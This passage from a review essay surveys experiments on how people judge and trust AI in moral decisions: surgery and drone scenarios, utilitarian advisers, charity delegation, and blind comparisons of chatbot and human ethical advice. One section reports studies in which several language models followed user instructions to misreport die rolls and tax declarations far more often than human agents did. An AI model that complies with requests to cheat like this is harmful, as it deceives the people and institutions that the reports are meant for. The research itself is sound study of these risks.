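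To see whether this explains the aversion, they used mediation analysis, which divides the gap between human and machine into parts. For the failed surgery, people rated the doctor 2.84 points higher on experience, and each extra point of experience went with about 0.26 more points of permissibility. Multiplying these gives 0.74 of the 0.90-point gap. Doing the same for the other studies, using Bigman and Gray's estimates, gives these approximate results:

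| Decision | Gap | Through agency | Through experience | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parole | 1.62 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Surgery, Jason dies | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.74 | −0.32 |
| Drone strike, children die | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Drone strike, both outcomes | 1.63 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Surgery, Jason recovers | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.36 | −0.30 |

A negative remainder means that people would have accepted the machine slightly more than the doctor if they had credited both with the same mind, though neither negative figure is statistically significant. Mind perception accounts for much of the gap in this analysis, but the contributions of thinking and feeling vary a lot between studies. When Jason recovered, the contribution of feeling wasn't significant.

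The bigger problem is that these figures are correlations. In every study in the table except the parole one, participants rated permissibility before they rated the mind, so people who had just rejected HealthComp may have rated its mind lower to match. There is some evidence that one judgement can influence another in this way. In the drone study with two outcomes, participants rated the decision-maker's mind higher when the strike succeeded (2.89) than when it killed children (2.56), although its description was the same in both cases.

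A better test is to change how much feeling the machine seems to have. Bigman and Gray had 240 people listen to HealthComp, which told some of them in a flat voice that it had no emotions and told others in an expressive voice that it did. The expressive version raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility only rose from 2.29 to 2.43, which wasn't significant. The mediation figures imply that the change in perceived mind should have added about 0.56, so something else must have counteracted it. Bigman and Gray suspect the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about machines that seem almost human.

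This leaves their account without its most important evidence but doesn't refute it, because the expressive machine still scored about two points below Dr. Jones on experience. An extra study with 485 people did find that they were more willing to let an officer order a drone strike if he was described as having more capacity for thought or for feeling. However, people expect officers to have feelings, so an officer who feels nothing is alarming in a way that a computer isn't.

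Later work also suggests that a more human manner isn't enough. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) studied people talking to chatbots in several countries. Humanlike design reliably made participants see the chatbot as more human, but it increased trust in some populations and may have reduced it in others. PsyPost's *new research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment where a chatbot answered moral dilemmas for members of a Chinese online panel. The chatbot's conversational style alone did little to change how much moral agency or emotion they saw in it.

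### Distrust of advisers who calculate

Another explanation is that people expect a machine to add up costs and benefits, and don't trust anyone who makes moral decisions that way. Researchers who had studied this distrust of other people suggested, in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, that it might carry over to machines. In nine experiments with more than 2,400 participants, they had found that people who refused to sacrifice one person to save several seemed more trustworthy than people who accepted the sacrifice. Participants also gave more money to those who refused, in a game where they relied on the other player to return some of it.

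Participants made an exception for people who accepted the sacrifice but said they found the decision difficult, trusting them as much as those who refused. This supports the worry that users will trust a chatbot because it seems to agonise. A developer can train a model to call a choice difficult whether or not anything in the model corresponds to difficulty.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested the idea with AI advisers in four studies of 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, each participant read two dilemmas and saw advice from either two human experts or two AI advisers. In one dilemma, people are hiding from soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding them. One adviser recommended the sacrifice for the greater good. The other rejected it, saying that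 killing is just wrong. The human and AI advisers used the same words.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less, were less willing to take their advice in future, and put more blame on anyone who followed it. They also distrusted utilitarian advisers of both kinds when the harm was a means to saving others, as with the baby. Disagreement with the advice did not fully explain this, because the distrust remained when Myers and Everett adjusted for each participant's own opinion.

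The second study added dilemmas about helping strangers instead of people close to home, such as whether a parent should give money to a malaria charity or toward a guide dog for a child at their son's school. Participants again trusted the utilitarian advisers less, but this time adjusting for their own opinions removed the difference. They also reported more surprise when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice, so people do seem to expect machines to be utilitarian.

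That expectation doesn't seem to explain the aversion. If it did, an AI that refused to smother the baby should have won people over by showing that it wasn't utilitarian. But in both studies, the gap in trust between human and AI advisers was no smaller when they gave non-utilitarian advice. In the second study's dilemmas about harming someone, the gap was somewhat larger after Myers and Everett adjusted for participants' opinions.

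They found one possible reason. When participants agreed with a human adviser, they expected to agree with that adviser again, but they were less inclined to expect this of an AI. They seem to have treated the AI's good advice as more of a fluke. Mind perception may again be part of the explanation. A person who refuses to kill shows that something holds her back, but when a machine gives the same answer, people may doubt that anything in it would hold it back next time.

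People's explanations can combine both ideas. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in the military, one participant said a robot adviser "does not know moral correctness. He only sees the end goal."

### Different standards for machines

Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed in 2015 that people apply different norms to humans and machines. They asked people to judge a repairman or a repair robot that could divert a runaway train in a coal mine, killing one miner to save four. People expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing.

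This fits the surprise that Myers and Everett measured. It also fits their finding that, after the same adjustment, human advisers lost more trust than AI advisers for recommending harm. But it doesn't explain why people trust AI advisers less overall, since people can hold a machine to a utilitarian standard in an emergency and still not want its advice.

### Someone to answer, and someone to listen

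People may also object because they want somebody to answer for the decision, which is the worry behind responsibility gaps. The 64 people who wanted Dr. Jones to decide with HealthComp's advice kept a doctor who could be held to account, but who also had feelings and could listen to the family. We can't tell from their choice which of these they cared about.

Agrawal (2023), in *From OECD to India*, reports that participants in OECD countries thought human experts more morally trustworthy and more responsible than AI. Indian participants held the two equally responsible but still trusted the humans more. At least in India, the preference for humans doesn't seem to depend on who is responsible. A more direct test would be to tell half the participants that a named doctor is responsible for everything HealthComp does, and see whether that half is more accepting of HealthComp. Neither Bigman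 and Gray nor Myers and Everett tried this.

More direct evidence suggests that people want someone to consider their own case. In 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found that people resisted medical AI partly because they thought it would overlook what was unusual about them. Those who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more, and resistance fell when the AI's care was tailored to each patient. In 2022, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found something similar for courts. People thought a human judge was fairer than an AI judge, but a hearing and an understandable decision made the AI seem fairer and reduced the gap.

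When these experiments changed the proposed cause, people's attitudes changed too, so this explanation is better supported than mind perception, at least for patients and people in court. It is less clear that it explains why people object to a computer ordering a drone strike on someone else.

### Surveys and other countries

Large opinion surveys have found similar resistance, although the best-known ones are a few years old. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 11,000 American adults in December 2022, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatment. Only 33% expected patients' health to get worse as a result, while 38% expected it to improve. As with Jason's operation, many people seem to dislike the idea for reasons other than the expected outcome.

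A 2018 Pew survey found that 56% of Americans considered it unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions, and 42% considered it acceptable. About a quarter of those who objected said every person's circumstances are different. This again suggests that people want someone to look at the individual case.

In a late 2020 Ipsos survey across 28 countries, conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 62% of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. Opponents could choose more than one reason. About two thirds said that such weapons would cross a moral line because machines shouldn't be allowed to kill, and just over half said that the weapons would be unaccountable. Support also depends on what the question tells people about the weapons. Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became more supportive when told that the weapons would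 protect American soldiers.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) extended the research on advice to 12 countries and 6,896 participants. People generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, particularly when the advice was utilitarian, so the aversion isn't limited to the British and North American workers in the earlier studies. Participants still moved their own judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological.

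The result also depends on which human the AI is compared with. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) found that people in China and the United States trusted AI less than those close to them but more than distant others. The study measured trust in general, not only in moral matters, but it suggests that people may be more willing to take a chatbot's advice over a stranger's than over a sister's. Dr. Jones is also a stranger, though one with professional standing.

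*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026), a study of 695 Americans, found that religious people were more open to moral advice from AI, contrary to a common assumption. But in a 2025 Pew survey, 73% of Americans said that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. The two findings are compatible, because someone may ask a chatbot how to settle a quarrel with a neighbour and still not want its advice about God.

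### What this means for a moral formula

Myers and Everett's results suggest that an explicit moral formula could worsen the unease that Conitzer described. The simplest formulas add up welfare, which people already expect machines to do and distrust them for. A hospital that published such a formula would confirm their suspicion. A 70-year-old patient, for example, would hardly trust a kidney program more after learning how strongly the survey's weights favoured the young.

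In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on an AI's accuracy and on whether people are comfortable with the kind of moral reasoning it uses.

But people don't seem to object to explicit principles as such. The adviser who said that killing is just wrong was also stating one. Myers and Everett's last study, with 377 people, shows what sort of principle they trust. An armed man has planted a bomb at a small company and will call off the explosion only if an employee called James kills a colleague. Four advisers say whether he should do it to save five others. They then answer again with a woman in James's place, and again with about 1,000 people to save:

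| Adviser | Save 5 | Save 5, a woman decides | Save 1,000 | Participants' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects the killing | no | no | no | highest |
| Always accepts it | yes | yes | yes | in between |
| Responds to the numbers | no | no | yes | in between |
| Responds to who decides | no | yes | no | lowest |

Nearly half of the participants picked the adviser that always accepted the killing as the one most likely to be an AI. They trusted it about as much as the adviser that responded to the numbers, and more than the one that changed its answer for no good reason. Consistency is therefore an advantage of using a formula, and a formula with firm prohibitions might do better than one that adds up welfare.

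A formula that people trust more isn't necessarily a better one. On average, participants agreed about equally with the adviser that never accepted the killing and the one that changed its answer to save 1,000 people, but they trusted the first more. A company that wanted its adviser to be popular would therefore choose the rigid rule, whether or not it was right. Myers and Everett warn that developers have an incentive to do this, and that an adviser could become less trustworthy as people came to trust it more.

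Their participants saw only a sentence or two of reasoning, so the studies don't show how people would react to a formula that a public inquiry had agreed on, or to a proof that a machine followed it. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) suggests that a formula might help when an AI's role is to make sure people comply with moral standards. Some of its 302 participants considered an AI in that role, and others considered one that makes moral decisions. Average preference for the AI was 46.89 in the compliance group and 34.47 in the decision group. In the compliance group, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the decision group. Patients who wouldn't want a machine to decide who deserves a kidney might still welcome one that checks whether surgeons have followed the published rules.

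## What people do when they can hand over a decision or take advice

In most of those studies, people judged a decision that somebody else would make, and their answers had no consequences. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a real decision of their own and let them hand it over.

Participants chose between two charities that protect young children. If they did nothing, the researchers would give $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net. They could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A. The researchers carried out the choices of about one participant in ten.

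Before choosing, half of the participants could delegate the decision to an AI and half to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would copy. Nobody who delegated found out which charity got the money.

In the first study, with 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the other person. In the second, which used representative samples totaling 4,843 people from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the other person. The gap didn't vary significantly with country, age, gender or ethnicity. So people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, but a large majority delegated to neither.

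People might have avoided the human delegate because they didn't want to burden a stranger. Hüholt and Szech tested this with another 592 Americans, telling some of them in red letters that the other person had already decided and wouldn't have to do anything. The share who delegated to the person was 11.6% with that message and 11% without it, while 18.6% delegated to the AI.

The AI was a neural network trained to imitate the choices of other participants who had decided for themselves. Participants knew nothing about how it worked, so some may have expected it to choose better than a person would.

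### Responsibility and convenient beliefs

One reason people delegate decisions is to shift responsibility. If they have doubts afterwards, they can tell themselves that they didn't make the decision. In 2012 the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed that when the person who benefits from an unfair decision has delegated it, other people also punish that person less.

Hüholt and Szech think that AI suits this purpose particularly well. Hardly anyone knows how good an AI is at moral decisions, so people who want to avoid a decision can persuade themselves that the AI will make it well. To test this, the researchers made the decision hypothetical for half of the participants in the second study, which gave them less responsibility to avoid. Everyone also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions on a scale from 1 to 5:

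| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated, when offered an AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Delegated, when offered a person | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rating of AI's ability, when offered an AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rating of AI's ability, when offered a person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

When the donation was real, more people delegated to the AI and fewer to the person. People also rated AI's ability higher, but only if they could delegate to it. The researchers randomly assigned people to the groups, so the groups should have started with the same opinions of AI. Being able to use it on a real decision seems to have improved those opinions.

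The effect on beliefs is small, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale. Participants gave their ratings after deciding, so some may have thought better of the AI to justify delegating to it, rather than delegating because they already thought well of it. The real and hypothetical versions also differed in time pressure as well as stakes, since people who kept a real decision had 20 seconds to make it. But if people had delegated to avoid the time pressure, they should have delegated more to the other participant too, and they delegated less.

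The reasons people gave in the first study are also revealing. Converted from percentages into numbers of people, they look like this:

| | Offered an AI | Offered a person |
|---|---|---|
| Could delegate | 400 | 400 |
| Delegated | 68 | 27 |
| Said the delegate would decide better | 30 | 1 |
| Said they wanted to hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |

Almost the same number of people in each group admitted to handing over responsibility. Most of the additional people who delegated to the AI may have expected a better decision. Hüholt and Szech suspect that this expectation was often an excuse, since participants had no evidence about the AI's quality. It may also have been sincere, because someone who assumes that an AI has read a lot about charities has a fairly good reason to prefer it to a random stranger.

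One result bears on Bigman and Gray's explanation that people reject moral machines because machines lack minds. Participants who could delegate a real decision to the AI rated AI slightly higher for feeling (1.83 out of 5) than those given a hypothetical one (1.70). Both ratings are very low, which fits the research reviewed in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), where people credit chatbots such as ChatGPT with moderate agency and hardly any feeling. But the difference suggests that how much mind people see in a machine depends partly on what they want from it.

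In the second study, 41% of people who found the decision very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. This suggests people are most likely to hand over hard moral decisions, for which it is hardest to check how well a machine decides.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Neither donation affected what participants earned. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision in which participants could earn more by lying. They saw ten die rolls and received one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60.

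One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reports to a simple program, and they differed in how they could instruct it:

| How participants reported | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

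There were 597 participants. In a second study with 801 people, delegating was optional and about half did it, with almost the same results.

To cheat with rules, participants had to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6", whereas with the dial they could ask for profit and let the program misreport the roll. The dial may exaggerate the difference, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. However, the researchers found the same pattern when they compared the totals that participants reported or requested.

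These results support using explicit rules, whether or not anything can be proved about the machine. People who have to write down what it will do are less likely to tell it to do something wrong. But people were still more honest when they reported the rolls themselves than when they wrote rules for the machine.

Köbis and colleagues also had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI agent. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by participants' own account, and this share did not differ significantly between human and AI agents. In a similar experiment, participants declared their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked AI agents to declare slightly less of their earnings (82.9%) than they asked human agents to declare (85%).

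AI agents complied with requests to cheat more often than human agents did. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied about 25% to 40% of the time, even though they earned more by complying. AI agents complied about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and about 95% of the time in the die-roll experiment. Reminding them about fairness and integrity reduced cheating, but three of the four models still usually complied. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. The four models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have replaced them all, so today's compliance rates may be different. The finding about rules and dials doesn't depend on those models, because it came from experiments with much simpler programs.

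Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group faces a shared risk. This may be because someone who instructs an agent in advance can't give in to temptation halfway through.

After trying the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of the participants in both of the later Köbis studies said they would rather do it themselves in future.

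### Comparing advice without knowing the source

An adviser leaves the final choice to the person they advise. To find out how people judge moral advice on its content, researchers have hidden its source, as in Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated explanations of why acts were right or wrong. They rated GPT-4's explanations above those of undergraduate philosophy students on several qualities, including intelligence and trustworthiness. When asked afterwards which explanations were GPT-4's, they did better than chance, perhaps because GPT-4's were better written.

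In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a more demanding benchmark than students, the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist", written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

But people may have been rating style. Chatbots write fluently and politely, and readers can easily mistake a well-organised answer for a wise one. The judges in Kilov and colleagues' experiment rated professional philosophers no higher than ordinary members of the public, so these ratings may not measure moral insight very well.

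In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to reduce the difference in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They used 20 dilemmas from his column, all published after the model's release, so that it couldn't have learned his answers. They also recruited people who might notice subtler faults, including 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi.

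Without knowing the sources, readers rated the two sets of advice as about equally useful. When they had to pick the more useful answer, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time:

| Panel | Picked GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Online workers | 59.6% |
| Academics and clergy | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |

The preference was statistically significant only among the online workers, and just 11 of the experts made this comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that readers found GPT-4's advice about as useful as a well-known columnist's, but weak evidence that experts prefer it.

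The model is still skilled at persuasion when it imitates Appiah's style. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026), Appiah attributed the result to that skill and to the model having found a "cultural average". Advice close to what most people already think will please most readers, whether or not it is right.

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, *PLOS One*, 2026), which Google DeepMind lists on its website, gives some support to the point about style. Participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, written by people or language models. They had no overall preference for the human ones, and they favoured the machine's in particularly hard moral cases. But their agreement also depended on features such as length, typing errors and the use of "I". They tended to disagree with justifications based on weighing costs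 and benefits, which fits the distrust of utilitarian advisers that Myers and Everett found.

### What a label changes

Meincke and colleagues then tested whether people would accept advice they knew came from an AI. They divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from an AI such as ChatGPT, rather than from a human expert, 27.4% of the time. The second group read advice from both, labeled by source, and picked the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read the same advice without the labels and picked the AI's 53.7% of the time.

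The question changed along with the information, so the results don't show that seeing good advice removed most of people's aversion. Someone can prefer to ask a person for advice and still find a machine's answer more useful. The researchers acknowledge this problem and regard only the comparison between the second and third groups as a clean test. In that comparison, the AI did about seven percentage points worse when the source was named.

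Other experiments have also found that labels affect people's judgements, though not always the same ones. In one of the studies in *Me vs. the machine?* (2025), everyone read the same advice from ChatGPT, but some participants thought another online worker had written it. Those who knew the source rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic. *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice* (2023) found that people rated the AI author as less competent but did not rate its advice lower. Both studies covered advice in general, so they may not apply fully to moral questions.

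Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with justifications they believed were AI-generated, regardless of who had written them. Prejudice against AI may explain some of this, but participants had to guess the source, so they may also have attributed justifications to AI because they disliked them. The experiments that assigned labels avoid this problem, and they also found some bias.

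### Advice that persuades without earning trust

People can find advice useful without following it. Landes and colleagues ran three studies in Britain to test whether an AI's moral advice changes people's answers, and whether the AI's reasons make a difference.

Participants considered everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

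In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Some thought it came from ChatGPT and others from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice, with no significant difference between the two supposed advisers. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, and as more trustworthy when the advice was unselfish.

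The second study tested whether a bad record would make an AI less persuasive. The 490 participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems. The researchers had told it to give half of them useless answers. One participant, who asked about lazy teammates on a group project, got suggestions that included daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-looking advice about a dilemma they had already answered. The useless answers greatly lowered its trustworthiness ratings, but didn't significantly change how much its advice shifted people's judgments.

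This is worrying if people keep taking advice from a machine that has just given nonsensical answers. They may also have reasonably judged that its latest answer was better, and their ratings of its quality did partly recover after they read that answer.

In the third study, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all 663 participants, but it supported the recommendation in different ways:

- With good reasons, such as what the seller could do with the extra $100.
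- With no reasons, only a restatement of the situation.
- With absurd reasons, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated if it sold for only $200.

Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Advice with good reasons moved them about 10 points, judging by the averages, but this was not significantly more. Advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this reversal and suggest treating it with caution. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it, without really weighing the reasons.

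In a similar experiment published in 2026, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues used a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. Adding a short justification to ChatGPT's recommendation didn't make it more persuasive there either.

However, the laptop dilemma may not show much about deference. Everybody knows why someone might want another $100, so participants who read the advice without reasons could supply the reason themselves. Restating the situation also reminded them of the better offer. A stronger test would use a consideration people are unlikely to think of, such as a rule that protects living kidney donors from pressure. If people who weren't given that reason still shifted their judgments as far as people who were, they would almost certainly be deferring.

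Participants relied on the AI's advice more than you would expect from their ratings of its trustworthiness, and most said the advice hadn't affected their answer. A developer who used only a questionnaire would therefore underestimate the AI's influence.

### Why people's choices differ from their opinions

The studies differ in several ways that could explain why people reject a moral machine in one experiment and use it in another:

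| Study | What participants did | Source | Stakes | Human alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray | Judged someone else's decision | shown | imagined | doctor or officer | strong preference for the human |
| Myers and Everett | Rated advisers | shown | imagined | human expert | more trust in the human |
| Hüholt and Szech | Decided or delegated | shown | real or imagined | another participant | more delegation to the AI |
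| Landes and colleagues, first study | Answered after reading advice | shown | imagined | philosopher | more trust in the human, equal persuasion |
| Meincke and colleagues, after reading | Picked the more useful advice | shown or hidden | imagined | columnist | roughly even |

People knew they were delegating the donation to an AI, so hiding the source can't explain why they did it. They delegated more to the AI than to the person even when the donation was hypothetical, so real stakes don't fully explain it either. But real stakes increased the gap from about 5 percentage points to 14.

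Who the human alternative is probably matters more. In the surgery scenario, the alternative to the computer, HealthComp, was a doctor who was trained for the job and cared about the patient, whereas in the donation experiment the alternative to the AI was a randomly chosen participant who knew no more than anybody else. Zhang, Jing and Gu's finding that people trust AI more than they trust distant others fits this explanation.

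A person's role probably matters too. Someone who has to make a difficult decision can benefit from delegating it, but an observer doesn't benefit and may see delegation as an evasion. In 2018 Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl found that when a task affected others, observers rewarded people less for delegating it to a machine than to a person. In a related study of driverless cars, Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues reported in 2016 that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but preferred not to ride in one.

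The decisions also differed in seriousness. Both charities help children, so a participant who delegated the donation knew the money would do some good either way, whereas a bad decision about Jason's operation could kill him.

The results also conflict less than the averages suggest. If 70% of people want to keep a moral decision and 30% are happy to give it to an AI, most will object in a survey, but the AI will still make many decisions.

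Both explanations could be true, and an experiment could test each by adding a charity analyst to the possible delegates and asking a separate group of observers to judge everyone's choices. If the human alternative explains the reversal, people should delegate to the analyst more often than to the AI. If people's role explains it, observers should disapprove of delegating to the AI even when the people deciding are keen to do it.

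### Explanations, rules and guarantees

Explanations didn't make advice significantly more persuasive in the experiments by Landes and colleagues and Krügel's team. They seem to matter more to people who are subject to a machine's decision. In the study of courts by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, an AI judge seemed fairer when its decision was understandable. In 2023 Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, who studies public administration, asked people to consider a rejected visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effects differed between the two cases.

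Too much explanation can reduce trust. René Kizilcec reported in 2016 on an online course where students graded one another's essays and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students whose grade was lower than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received a short account of how the adjustment worked. Those who also received the detailed scores behind the adjustment again trusted the process less.

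This difference makes some sense, because people can ignore advice about a laptop, but someone who is refused a visa can't ignore the refusal and needs the reasons in order to appeal. Patients ranked by a hospital's AI couldn't ignore the ranking either, so explanations might help the hospital more than the advice experiments suggest.

The effect of a stated rule is less clear. Köbis and colleagues showed that writing rules changes what people ask a machine to do, but they didn't test whether the people affected find a machine with written rules more acceptable. The study of AI as a compliance agent changed the machine's role, but didn't compare the same decision with and without a published rule.

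None of these experiments offered people a formal proof that a machine follows its rules, so they can't show whether a proof would reassure anyone. The closest evidence is Bigman and Gray's finding that a better success rate made people view the machine more favorably only when they could compare the machine with the doctor.

Having some control over a decision may reassure people more than a promise does. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting program if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The program forecast students' test scores, so the finding may not apply to moral decisions.

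Researchers could test the effect of guarantees directly by describing the same kidney program to four groups of patients. The first group would learn only that the program ranks patients, the second would see its published rules, and the third would see the rules and learn that independent experts had proved the program follows them. The fourth would hear about an equally impressive proof of something irrelevant, such as that the program never takes more than a second. If the fourth group were as willing to accept the ranking as the third, patients would be reassured by the word "proof" regardless of what had been proved.
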